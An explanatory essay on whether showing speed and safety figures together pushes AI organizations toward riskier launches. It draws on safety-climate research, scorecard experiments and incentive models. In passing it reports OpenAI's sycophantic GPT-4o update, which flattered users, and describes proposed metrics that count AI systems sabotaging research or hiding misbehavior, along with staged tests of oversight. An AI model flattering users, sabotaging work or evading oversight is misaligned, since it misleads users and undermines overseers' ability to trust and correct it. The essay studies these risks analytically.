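# How reporting speed and safety measures together affects the risks organizations take with AI

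## What it means to report speed and safety together

Organizations that build or deploy artificial intelligence (AI) track how fast they ship, and many now also track some measure of safety. A joint report shows both measures to the same decision-maker at the same time. The argument for joint reporting is that managers who see only the schedule will focus on meeting it. The concern is that a reassuring safety number makes it easier to approve a launch that should have been delayed.

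Suppose a manager has to decide whether to launch her company's new AI customer-service assistant. Her dashboard shows nine days to launch and 82% of required reviews complete. She can delay the launch, hurry the outstanding reviews, or waive them. The time to launch is clear, but the 82% could mean either that two minor forms are missing or that nobody has yet tried to make the assistant leak customer data.

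### Speed, safety and compliance metrics

A speed metric measures how fast or how much an organization ships. Examples include days to launch and the Pentagon's velocity metrics for AI projects. *WhatsCode* (2025), an account of an AI coding system at WhatsApp, adds feature development velocity and the volume of automated code changes.

A safety metric measures harm, hazard or protection. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several for companies that use AI to do AI research. One counts incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the work, for example by sabotaging an experiment. Another is the share of AI-generated outputs found to have defects, broken down by how much oversight they received. A third comes from a staged test in which a company instructs an AI system to misbehave and records how often its oversight catches the attempt.

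A compliance metric, such as the 82%, is a weaker kind of safety metric because it records whether people carried out the required steps, not whether the system is safe. The gap between the two can be large. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, but they warn that the documented permissions may not match practice and that the approvals may be perfunctory. Published ratings can measure safety even less directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of AI companies, and one company's policy got 50% for its go/no-go protocol and 0% for naming the people who own each risk. A company could quickly raise those scores by rewriting its policy, without making any model safer.

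A metric with "safety" in its name can still measure speed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes "safety trials" at Meta of a tool that suggests code changes in response to reviewers' comments. The first trial showed regressions, so the engineers held back the wider rollout and changed the tool. A second trial showed no regressions. The engineers were mainly guarding against longer code review times, and review time is a speed metric.

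### Four ways of pairing them

The weakest way to pair the figures is to show both. The manager sees them, and nothing happens automatically as a result.

An organization can also reward both speed and safety by tying pay or promotion to each. People then have a reason to care about the safety figure, but also to work out which figure brings the larger reward. O'Neill, Wolfe and Holley (2015), in *Performance Measurement, Incentives and Organisational Culture*, argue that employees will pursue whichever target carries the greatest incentive. They also doubt that an organization can show people a figure without creating an incentive, because people who expect managers to judge them by it will start working to improve it, even if managers collect it only for information.

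When an organization publishes both measures, customers, regulators and competitors can see them. A bad safety figure then does the organization more damage, and the organization has more reason to make the figure look better than it is. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive AI metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. This would inform regulators without giving any one company a public score to defend.

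Finally, an organization can use the safety metric as a gate, so that work can't proceed until the metric reaches a set level. Software teams do something similar with error budgets, which halt new releases once a service has failed too often. An organization can also make bonuses depend on a safety condition without stopping work. O'Neill and colleagues describe one that pays no executive an annual bonus in a year with a death or a total permanent disability.

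OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when safety warnings are reported but can't block a release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track overall progress, and it had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update. It then found that the model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI has since promised to block launches on qualitative warnings even when user trials look good. In this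 case, OpenAI gave more weight to user approval than to the testers' warnings. OpenAI doesn't blame the schedule in its account, so the case is evidence about warnings that can't block a launch more than about speed.

### Towards speed, compared with what?

A claim that joint reporting "shifts decisions towards speed" needs to specify what joint reporting is being compared with. Suppose a manager accepts the most risk when she sees only the schedule, the least when she sees only the safety results, and an amount in between when she sees both. Adding safety results to a schedule-only report would then move her towards safety, while adding the schedule to a safety-only report would move her towards speed. Two researchers studying the same dashboard could therefore correctly report opposite effects if they compared it with different earlier reports.

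People in the same company also start with different information. A product manager knows the launch date whether or not it appears on a dashboard, so a joint report would realistically add only a safety figure for her. A safety review board may see only test results, in which case the report would add a countdown to launch. If these additions have opposite effects, the average across both groups could be near zero even though each group was affected.

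More troublingly, the joint report could lead to more risk than the schedule alone. With no safety figure, the manager might worry about what she doesn't know and ask around. With "82% complete" in front of her, she might stop worrying. Only such an increase in risk would show that adding a safety figure backfires, which is a much stronger claim than saying that a countdown makes a safety board less patient.

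A shift towards speed here means that decision-makers accept more risk or cut more protective work than before to gain the same amount of time. A team that launches sooner because its tests now run faster hasn't made this shift, since it hasn't given up any safety.

### Production pressure and safety climate

Safety researchers have studied this conflict for decades in other kinds of work. They use the term "production pressure" when the push to keep up output or stay on schedule leads people to cut protective work. *Production Pressures* (Carayon, 2007) takes its definition from a 1994 survey of Californian anesthesiologists, which describes pressures and incentives on staff "to place production, not safety, as their primary priority". In that survey, 49% of respondents had seen a colleague pressured to give anesthesia in a way they considered unsafe.

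Carayon discusses a small, ordinary case. An anesthesiologist called in sick, and a colleague who was already overseeing three operations protested but agreed to cover a ten-minute procedure so that the patient wouldn't have to wait. In the rush, he pulled the wrong vial and gave a longer-acting muscle relaxant than he intended. The patient suffered no lasting harm. Keeping a patient waiting was enough pressure to make the doctor rush, even though nobody had told him to be careless and he had no dashboard in front of him.

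Managers can find this kind of pressure hard to see. After NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, Admiral Gehman, who led the investigation, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure and that the workers had all reported a lot of it (Cowing, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, 2003). A joint report wouldn't necessarily have closed that gap, because it shows the schedule and the state of safety but not how much pressure people feel. *Production pressure and its relationship to safety* (Hashemian and Triantis, 2023) reviews the research and calls for systems that monitor the pressure itself.

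How people respond to the pressure depends on what they think the organization wants. Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much safety counts when it competes with output. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, argue that employees can't learn this ranking from a single rule or announcement, so they infer it from what repeatedly happens when the two goals conflict. A supervisor who tells workers to skip certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind shows them that output comes first, regardless of company policy. Supervisors also have more influence than head office because they give praise and criticism every day, whereas performance reviews happen once a year. In Zohar and Luria's data, the company-wide climate affected safe behavior only through the climate in each work group.

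A new joint report may mean little at first. Employees learn what it means when the speed and safety figures first conflict and someone has to choose between them. If a launch goes ahead with the safety figure at 82%, and the next one does too, then 82% becomes the requirement. A formal right to stop the work can lose its force in the same way. Carayon describes a car plant where any worker could halt the assembly line, but whoever did so became known as the weak link, so in practice workers couldn't use the right.

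Decent evidence links safety climate to actual harm. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) pooled earlier studies and found that perceived management commitment to safety predicted injuries more robustly than any other part of the climate. However, cause and effect are hard to separate. O'Neill and colleagues point out from the same analysis that past injuries predict the climate better than the climate predicts future injuries.

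### Rasmussen's model of drift

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain how organizations full of competent people end up in accidents. He pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. If work crosses the first, the firm fails economically. If it crosses the second, the workload becomes unacceptable. If it crosses the third, the safety edge, people lose control of the process and an accident may follow. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Meanwhile, management pushes for efficiency and workers look for the way that takes least effort. These two steady pressures move work away from the economic and workload edges and, over time, towards the safety edge.

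People rarely notice the movement because well-designed systems have several layers of defense, so someone can skip one layer and nothing happens. The danger of skipping it depends on which other layers people have skipped, perhaps in another department. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had each tried, at different times, to be cost-effective in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect of their decisions.

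Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, because people adapt to a margin and use it up. He thought safety campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe work, but only while they continue. He favored finding the limit of safe operation, making it visible to the people who work near it, and giving them a chance to learn how to handle it.

This is probably the best theoretical argument for joint reporting. Organizations can already see the schedule, so they should also see how close they are to the edge of safe operation. But the argument only works if the safety figure tracks that distance. Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and a count of completed reviews is a poor measure of distance from the edge. He also didn't expect a visible edge to keep people far away from it. He thought that working close to a known edge might be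 safer than demanding wide margins that wear away unpredictably. So a good safety metric could well make a company faster, which on his account is not necessarily bad.

NASA had versions of both figures before it lost Columbia. SpaceRef, a space news site, described a screen saver that counted down, to the second, to the launch of a space station module more than a year away. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's safety office had told an October 2002 readiness review there was a 99% probability that foam would not break off the same part of the fuel tank again. The Board counted foam loss there on about 10% of missions. Managers approved the flight under review and concluded that the launch schedule didn't need to change. On the next flight, Columbia's last, foam came off the same spot. The Board thought the schedule had probably influenced the managers' decision.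 One case can't separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of a badly wrong number, but it does show that having a precise safety figure alongside a demanding schedule doesn't always restrain the schedule.

Rasmussen built his model largely on accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so his evidence leaves out organizations that drifted for a while and then stopped. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation, reproduces the drift. Because the simulation starts from Rasmussen's assumptions, it shows that they are consistent with each other, but it can't show how common the drift is.

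### A proposal to compare safety research with capabilities research

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research. Chan and colleagues worry that it could speed up safety research less than capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. One reason to expect this is that safety is harder to measure. If an AI system may be hiding its misbehavior, researchers can't easily tell whether their safety methods are improving. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies track progress in automating both kinds of research and compare the two.

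The easiest way to compare AI progress in safety research and capabilities research is to give AI systems test tasks from both and see how quickly the scores rise on each. Companies can also survey their staff, for example by asking how much AI tools speed up their work in percentage terms, and compare the safety team's answers with those of the team that trains new models. Randomized trials comparing AI systems with people and with mixed teams would provide stronger evidence but take far more work. The paper lists fourteen metrics and describes many of them as most useful in combination. For example, a rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions is more worrying if defects in AI-generated work are also rising.

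The main comparison is between two speeds, though it is easy to mistake for a joint report of speed and safety. Suppose AI tools make safety researchers 40% faster and capabilities researchers 30% faster. The comparison looks good, but the company's models could still be getting more dangerous. To find out whether they are, the company would also need the incident and defect counts.

Chan and colleagues describe a problem with joint reports when they discuss their paper's limitations. They write that if automation does favor safety research, "the perception that safety is progressing adequately could encourage more risk-taking". They present this as a possibility and offer no data on it.

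### The state of the direct evidence

Nobody appears to have tested joint reporting of speed and safety in an AI organization. To test it properly, researchers would give some teams only the speed figure, some only the safety figure, and some both, then record what each team launched, when, and what went wrong.

The closest work addresses related questions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to study when to release an AI system that could find software vulnerabilities. One input is the cost of delay, which differs between labs and can't be observed by outsiders, so the paper uses a range of values. Its estimates of what the AI can do come from language models playing a panel of five security experts. The model can clarify when waiting is worthwhile, but it doesn't include managers reading reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives guidance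 on how developers should justify a release after evaluating the risks, but doesn't test how people make that decision.

Surveys suggest that production pressure is common in AI work. In *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll by the consultancy EY, 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI, though the word "exhaustive" makes that easy to agree with. The poll's finding that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight may be more telling. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 45% of respondents named pressure to ship quickly as the top barrier to governing AI. These answers describe priorities and obstacles, so they don't show what would happen if a company changed its dashboard. The best available evidence on that comes from experiments and field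 studies outside AI.

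## How people weigh a speed figure against a safety figure

Suppose the manager's next dashboard shows 12 days to launch and 94% compliance, in two boxes of the same size. To make a decision, she has to notice both figures, work out whether each is good or bad, decide how much each one matters, and choose what to do if one looks good and the other doesn't. Making the boxes the same size helps her notice both figures, but it doesn't help her judge whether 94% is good or how many days of delay the missing 6% justifies.

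A person's judgment of a launch is roughly a weighted sum, $w_1S + w_2C$, where $S$ is how good the speed figure looks to her, $C$ is how good the compliance figure looks to her, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights she gives them. Nobody can see these weights, and people aren't very good at reporting their own, so researchers infer them from ratings. One way is to invent two employees, one ahead on measure A and the other ahead by the same margin on measure B. Someone who weighs A and B equally should rate both employees the same, and a gap in the ratings shows which measure counted for more.

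Much of this research uses the balanced scorecard, a report that Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed in 1992 because they thought businesses relied too heavily on financial figures. It puts financial results next to measures of customers, internal processes, and learning and growth. This is fairly similar to a joint report on speed and safety, because managers already know how to read financial figures and schedules, and the company adds less familiar measures hoping managers will give them weight too. But participants in these experiments rate someone's performance rather than approve launches, and the findings about profit may not apply to speed.

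### Measures that every team shares

Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested whether people use every measure on such a report. According to Taylor (2004), 58 MBA students rated the managers of two divisions of a clothing company. Each division's scorecard had eight measures common to both divisions, such as sales growth, and eight unique to that division, such as the share of catalog orders filled with errors. The students gave higher ratings when the common measures looked good, but the unique measures had no detectable effect on the ratings.

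According to Weiler's *Mitigating Common Measures Bias* (2020), the usual explanation is mental effort. Comparing one division's catalog errors with another's mystery-shopper results takes more thought than comparing the two divisions' sales growth.

An AI company with ten products would have the same problem. Every team has a launch date, so days to launch is a common measure, but the most informative safety tests are often unique to one product. A customer-service assistant needs a test of whether strangers can talk it into revealing customer data, while a coding tool needs a test of whether it writes insecure code. An executive comparing all ten teams would probably rely on the launch dates, and might also rely on the compliance percentage, since every team has one. The bias could therefore lead her to favor a generic compliance metric over a tailored test that is more informative about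 safety.

The original result may be too strong, though. In Lipe and Salterio's study, every result was above target, and the good results were only about four percentage points better than the weaker ones. Gagne, Hollister and Tully (2006), in *Using the Balanced Scorecard*, reused the same measures but set results either 20% above or 20% below target. Among the 38 participants with usable data, good results on the unique measures raised the average rating from 69.5 to 83.0 out of 100. Good results on the common measures raised it from 71.9 to 80.6, a smaller effect that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

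Gagne and colleagues changed both the size of the gaps and whether performance crossed the target, so they couldn't tell which change made people pay attention. Their participants had also read about scorecards, discussed them and practiced building one. Still, the result suggests that people notice unfamiliar measures but ignore small differences in them. A safety figure that varies between 92% and 96% may have little influence for months, then a great deal when it drops to 70%.

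### Records against opinions

Some safety information doesn't come as a measurement. A tester might say that the assistant seems too eager to agree with customers, and the manager has to weigh that comment against figures from a database.

In *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, Dai, Kuang and Tang (2016) had 71 professional managers on a training program in China each play a human resources director and rate the heads of two distribution centers. One head was further above target on two measures from company records, such as use of warehouse capacity. The other was further above target, by the same margin, on two measures from a vice president's ratings, such as handling emergencies. The researchers told the managers that the vice president's ratings had been about as accurate and reliable as the records.

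The managers still preferred the head with the better records, by 82.5 points to 80.8. Dai and colleagues asked 34 other managers how important each measure was, without saying where the data came from, and this group rated the two almost equally. The preference therefore apparently didn't come from a belief that warehouse capacity mattered more than emergencies.

In a second experiment, 40 managers rated two heads, one better at innovation and the other at using warehouse capacity, and only the source of the innovation score changed. The managers rated the head who was better at innovation 1.8 points lower than the other when the score came from the vice president, but 1.9 points higher when it came from project records. The difference between the two conditions was only marginally significant, but in a rerun with a slightly different scale, managers again favored the measure that came from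 records when the innovation score was someone's estimate.

Dai and colleagues attribute this to "lay scientism", the belief that information is more scientific when it doesn't depend on human judgment. The effect is small, under two points on a hundred-point scale, and they acknowledge that showing both heads side by side may have sharpened the contrast. An effect this small would matter mainly in close decisions, which could easily include a launch with good figures and one uneasy tester.

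Because both figures come from records, this bias favors both of them over the tester, rather than 12 days over 94%. A company that replaces conversations about safety with a joint report could therefore give its most experienced people less influence, even if the report includes a safety figure.

### Measures that people feel free to drop

People may also understand a measure but decide that it isn't really part of the job. Bento, Mertins and White (2016), in *Ideology and the Balanced Scorecard*, asked participants to evaluate two managers at a commercial bank whose financial and social responsibility results conflicted. Participants were more willing to drop the social responsibility measures from the evaluation than the financial ones. Their appraisals and bonus decisions also favored financial performance. How relevant they considered social responsibility depended partly on their own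 views and partly on what they believed shareholders wanted.

In a follow-up chapter in *Beyond Perceptions, Crafting Meaning* (edited by Lehman, 2019), the same researchers showed participants four branch managers, one for each combination of high or low financial performance and high or low sustainability performance. Sustainability results affected appraisals and bonuses, but less than financial results did. Participants seemed to give sustainability less weight both when punishing poor results and when rewarding good ones.

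AI companies probably have more reason to care about safety than banks have to care about social responsibility, since an assistant that leaks customer data creates an immediate business problem. But the finding about shareholders should still apply to AI companies, because it resembles what Zohar and Luria found about safety climate. A manager who believes her superiors care mostly about the launch date has a reason to treat the compliance figure as optional, wherever it appears on the page.

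There is some evidence that this happens outside experiments. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied a scorecard-based bonus plan at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank, for several years. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, supervisors had enough discretion to ignore measures on the scorecard, add factors that weren't on it, and change the criteria from one period to the next. They gave financial measures more weight than non-financial ones, and gave no extra weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. Because the supervisors were setting bonuses, the case mixes the effects of pay with the effects of reading a report.

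These studies compare the weights people give to measures shown together. They don't compare a joint report with one that shows only the schedule, so they don't show that adding a safety figure makes decisions riskier. A safety figure that gets half the weight it deserves can still make a manager more cautious than no safety figure would, just as sustainability results still affected the bank ratings. But the studies predict that managers will give speed more weight than safety, so a joint report would do less for safety than its equal display of the two figures suggests.

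### Why 12 days is easier to judge than 94%

The psychologist Christopher Hsee argues that a number influences people more when they can tell whether it is good or bad, a property he calls evaluability.

Hsee (1996) asked people to price second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of the dictionaries offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. Those who saw both offered about $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. People know that a torn cover is bad without comparing dictionaries, but most can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see how many another dictionary has.

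Hsee (1998) asked some people to judge one of two dinnerware sets. Those who saw 24 intact pieces judged their set more favorably than those who saw 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones judged theirs. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so it was at least as useful. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies, found similar reversals, and argued that evaluability, or how easily people can judge an attribute on its own, explains them.

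In Hsee's "joint evaluation" condition, people saw two dictionaries side by side. Despite the similar name, a joint report shows two facts about one launch, which is more like seeing a single dictionary with its number of entries and the state of its cover. Putting 12 days next to 94% doesn't make 94% any easier to judge, because the number of days doesn't show what a good compliance score would be. To judge the 94%, the manager needs the compliance scores of other launches.

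She can compare 12 days with the planned date, how long the last launch took, and what she could do with another week. She may have nothing to compare 94% with except school marks, where 94% is excellent. In that case, besides getting too little weight, the figure looks good when it might not be, so giving it more weight would make her more willing to launch.

Suppose the 94% means that the team has finished 47 of 50 required checks. If the dashboard showed that one of the three outstanding checks is the test for leaking customer data, and that the last five launches had none outstanding when they went ahead, the manager could see that this launch is unusual. But a comparison with past launches could also mislead her. If the last five averaged 85%, then 94% would look like an improvement, even if all six launches were unsafe. Evaluability affects how strongly people respond to a figure, but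 it can't correct for the statistical weakness of many safety figures.

### When the figure replaces the goal

Surrogation means treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. A manager who does this stops asking whether the assistant is safe and instead asks whether its safety figure has reached 100%. She may give that figure as much weight as the schedule, but she no longer considers what it leaves out.

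A joint report could make a launch decision look like a trade-off between two numbers. If a team has 12 days left and 6% of its compliance checks to go, the obvious plan is to finish those checks within 12 days. But if two of the three outstanding checks are forms and the third is a difficult security test, the team can raise the compliance figure to 98% by filling in the forms. The dashboard then shows progress on compliance and no delay, though nobody has learned anything new about whether the AI assistant leaks data.

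Dai and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people chose between a more powerful stereo and one with a richer sound. When the experimenters gave power as a technical figure and richness as a matter of personal experience, most people chose the more powerful stereo, even though they said they would enjoy the other more. People presumably buy a stereo to enjoy it, but most participants let a specification override that aim. In full surrogation, they would have stopped noticing the difference between power and enjoyment. They could still tell the two apart, so the experiment isn't a clean test of surrogation.

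Showing the compliance figure in a bigger box or setting a clearer target for it might help a manager who underweights it, but could make things worse if she mistakes it for a measure of safety. In that case, she would do better with a reminder of the gap between compliance and safety, such as a list of risks that the figure doesn't cover.

### User approval and testers' unease at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI launched and then withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The case shows how the biases in the experiments could affect decisions at an AI company, although OpenAI was weighing user approval against a qualitative warning, not speed against compliance.

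The problem began in training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra training signal. It also made other changes, some meant to improve how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests generally produced good results. The user trial was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their responses with those of everyone else. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. User approval was therefore part of both the model's training and its testing. A model that had learned to flatter people would be likely to pass such a test, so the good result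 was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Testers warned that the model felt slightly off during what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", in which experts spend time talking to each new model. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in this round of testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI later said that launching the model was the wrong decision.

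The decision fits the findings of both Dai and Hsee. The A/B results came from records and had an obvious comparison, the existing model, while "slightly off" was an opinion with no scale. But Dai and colleagues told their participants that the opinions were as reliable as the records, and nobody could have assured OpenAI of that. If testers often have vague misgivings about models that turn out fine, it was reasonable to give this warning less weight. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens, and a company can't know how seriously to take a warning without a record of past warnings and what followed from them.

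OpenAI promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings, began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to improve its standard tests and A/B experiments, let some users opt in to an "alpha" phase before certain launches, and publish known limitations with each update.

The sycophancy tests should help, as the experiments would predict, because they turn a vague worry into a number that people can weigh against other numbers. But they only measure a problem that OpenAI has already had. The next unfamiliar problem will probably also start as somebody's hunch, so the promise to block launches on qualitative warnings is the more important change. That promise is also harder to keep, because someone will have to block a launch while the numbers look good.

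### Layouts that help the safety figure

Sorting measures under headings doesn't ensure that people give a safety figure enough weight, and it can lead them to give more weight to the figures competing with it. In *Financial versus non-financial information*, Cardinaels and van Veen-Dirks (2010) asked participants to play senior executives evaluating two business-unit managers. Some saw the measures sorted into the four scorecard categories, and others saw an unsorted list. Sorting led participants to give financial results more weight when the managers differed in those results, but it had no effect when the managers differed in non-financial results.

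In a second experiment, Cardinaels and van Veen-Dirks added a plus, minus or equals sign to show whether each result was above, below or on target. With these markers, sorting the measures into categories made people give more weight to whichever category contained the difference, including the non-financial ones. "Speed" and "Safety" headings might therefore mostly add weight to the figure that readers already understand, unless the report also marks which results are bad. A minus sign next to 94% would stop the manager from reading it as an excellent mark. The sign depends on the target, so 94% would get a plus if the company set the target at 90%.

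The order of the measures also seems to matter. In Lehman's volume, Bento and colleagues cite research showing that evaluators emphasize the measures they see first, and note that scorecards usually begin with financial measures. Putting the safety figure above the launch date would take little effort, but it probably wouldn't help much if readers can't interpret the figure.

There is better evidence for explaining why a measure is included. In another paper called *The Balanced Scorecard*, Banker, Chang and Pizzini found that evaluators relied more on measures linked to a division's strategy than on common measures, but only when they were told about those links. Otherwise, they relied on the common measures. For the customer-service assistant, the report could say that the company is selling the product to banks and would lose them after one leak of customer data. The manager could then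 see how the leak test relates to something they are trying to achieve.

A more demanding approach is to have people score each measure separately before they make an overall judgment. Weiler describes an experiment by Roberts and colleagues in which participants did this for sixteen measures, after which a formula combined the scores and participants could adjust the total. This reduced the bias towards common measures, presumably because nobody could skip the difficult ones. A launch committee could do something similar by having each member judge the safety results before seeing the schedule. That would be slower than reading a dashboard, and nobody seems to have tried it with speed and safety figures.

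Telling people to consider everything has had mixed results. Kang and Fredin (2012), in *The balanced scorecard*, report using feedback about the importance of all the measures to overcome the bias. But in a much older experiment that Weiler describes, people kept overweighting common information even after the researchers told them not to.

Weiler's own results suggest that training can change what people say more than what they do. He had 108 undergraduates rate two division managers before and after watching a three-minute video. Half watched a video about the balanced scorecard, and the other half watched one about how to use a semicolon. The scorecard video led students to report giving more importance to non-financial measures. Yet only the importance they reported giving to one division's financial measures predicted changes in their ratings. A second experiment replaced the video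 with more hands-on training and produced much the same pattern. A company that wants to know whether its joint report works should therefore look at which launches its managers delay, because managers may sincerely misjudge how much they weigh safety.

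## How rewarding both measures divides effort

Now suppose the company pays the manager according to her dashboard, with one bonus for launching quickly and another for good safety results. She then has to decide how to divide her week between the two goals, because trying to make the assistant leak customer data takes time away from getting it launched.

In economics, the multitask problem is the difficulty of rewarding several tasks when effort on one takes effort away from another and some are hard to measure.

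### The multitask model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1991. In a simple version, the manager chooses how much effort to put into speed, $e_1$, and into safety, $e_2$. Effort costs her something, such as tiredness or lost evenings:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + \gamma e_1 e_2$$

The squared terms make each extra hour harder for her than the one before. The last term represents the conflict between the tasks. When $\gamma$ is above zero, working hard on speed makes every hour of safety work harder, because she is already busy.

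The company pays her a salary plus $\beta_1$ for each unit of speed effort and $\beta_2$ for each unit of safety effort. She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as it earns. That happens when $\beta_1 = e_1 + \gamma e_2$ and $\beta_2 = e_2 + \gamma e_1$. Solving the two equations gives her safety effort:

$$e_2 = \frac{\beta_2 - \gamma\beta_1}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

If the result is negative, she does no safety work at all. Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and a speed weight of 1:

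| Safety weight | Speed effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A safety weight of 0.5 produces no safety effort, even though it is half the speed weight. Because the manager is putting one unit of effort into speed, even the first bit of safety work costs her 0.5 per unit, which is all the bonus pays. Raising the safety weight to 0.8 increases safety effort to 0.4 and reduces speed effort from 1 to 0.8.

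The company could also get safety effort by rewarding speed less. If it keeps the safety weight at 0.5 and cuts the speed weight from 1 to 0.6, safety effort rises from zero to about 0.27, but speed effort falls to about 0.47.

In this model, the effect of paying for both speed and safety depends on what the company paid for before. Adding a safety bonus to an existing speed bonus raises safety effort or leaves it unchanged, while adding a speed bonus to an existing safety bonus reduces it.

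Most people do some careful work without a bonus, and Holmström and Milgrom allowed for that. Suppose the manager's own interest in her work acts like a weight of 0.4 on each task. With no bonuses, her effort on each is about 0.27. If the company adds a speed bonus of 0.6, her safety effort drops to zero. Adding a safety bonus of 0.3 would restore it to about 0.27, but the company would then be paying for safety effort it previously got without a bonus.

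The division of effort depends heavily on $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, the two tasks compete for almost the same hours. The manager does no safety work until the safety weight passes 0.9, and no speed work once it reaches 1.11, so a company aiming for a balance could easily get only one of the two. But $\gamma$ can also be negative. Good automated tests, for example, may help a team both ship faster and catch more faults, in which case a bonus for speed alone would increase safety effort. Nobody seems to have estimated $\gamma$ for an AI team, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the size of the effect.

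### Noisy measures deserve weaker rewards

A company can't see effort directly, only figures that depend partly on luck. A careful team can have a bad quarter because one customer ran into a rare failure. If a large bonus depends on such a figure, the manager's pay depends heavily on luck, and most people want extra money to accept that risk. The company therefore does better to attach smaller bonuses to figures that depend more on luck.

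For a single task with the same kind of effort cost, the best weight is

$$\beta = \frac{B}{1 + r\sigma^2}$$

where $B$ is what a unit of effort is worth to the company, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $r$ is how strongly the manager dislikes risk. With no noise, the company pays the full value of the effort. When $r\sigma^2 = 1$, it pays half.

With two competing tasks, noise in the safety figure also changes the best reward for speed. If the company can measure speed perfectly and wants some of both kinds of effort, its best speed weight is

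$$\beta_1 = B_1 - \gamma(B_2 - \beta_2)$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of speed and safety effort. Suppose speed effort is worth 1, safety effort is worth 1.5, and $\gamma$ is still 0.5. With perfect measures, the company would set the weights at 1 and 1.5. Now suppose noise halves the safety weight to 0.75. The best speed weight falls to 0.625, although the speed figure is as accurate as ever. If the company left the speed weight at 1, safety effort would be 0.33. With the lower speed weight, it is 0.58.

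A company that can't measure safety well should therefore pay less for speed too. This is probably the model's most useful implication for AI companies, and it is easy to miss because a company designing a safety bonus has no obvious reason to reconsider its launch bonus.

A measure can be free of noise and still be flawed. The 94% on the manager's dashboard is an exact count, so by the argument about luck, the company could attach a large bonus to it, even though she can raise it with paperwork alone. Similarly, workers who would lose a bonus if anyone got hurt may hide their injuries. George Baker's 1992 model of incentive pay covers measures like these, which reward work somewhat different from what the company wants.

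### What happened when companies paid for output

IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, a research review by the economist Ann Bartel, describes several companies that had this problem. In the 1990s, Safelite Auto Glass began paying its installers for each windshield they fitted. Productivity rose by over 40% within a year, but quality fell. Safelite responded by making installers repair their faulty windshields before they took on new jobs. This is simpler than a separate quality bonus, because installers who did poor work had to wait longer to start their next paid job.

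In an experiment at five Chinese electronics manufacturers, researchers offered some workers extra money for higher productivity. Output rose, and so did the defect rate, but only among workers whose base pay was a flat wage. The researchers suspected that workers already paid per item had little room left to speed up.

When employers weakened the reward for output, workers shifted effort away from it, as the model predicts. An international law firm had paid its partners only for the hours they billed to clients. It cut that commission and added a bonus for other work, such as training junior lawyers. The partners then billed fewer hours and spent more time on the other work. When physicians in Quebec moved from a fee for each service to a daily rate plus smaller fees, they provided fewer billable services and spent longer on each.

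Paying for many things at once worked less well at a distributor of heating and plumbing products. One of its UK divisions replaced a bonus based on branch profits with one based on 16 equally weighted measures. Compared with a similar division that kept the old bonus, sales rose but so did costs, and profits didn't improve overall. They did improve in branches with more experienced managers, who apparently worked out how to trade the measures off against each other. Equal weights gave less experienced managers no guidance on those tradeoffs, and a bonus split evenly between speed and safety wouldn't give an inexperienced manager of AI work much guidance either.

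Bartel warns that these are studies of individual companies, and that a company often changes other things when it changes its pay.

### Why piece rates sometimes improve quality

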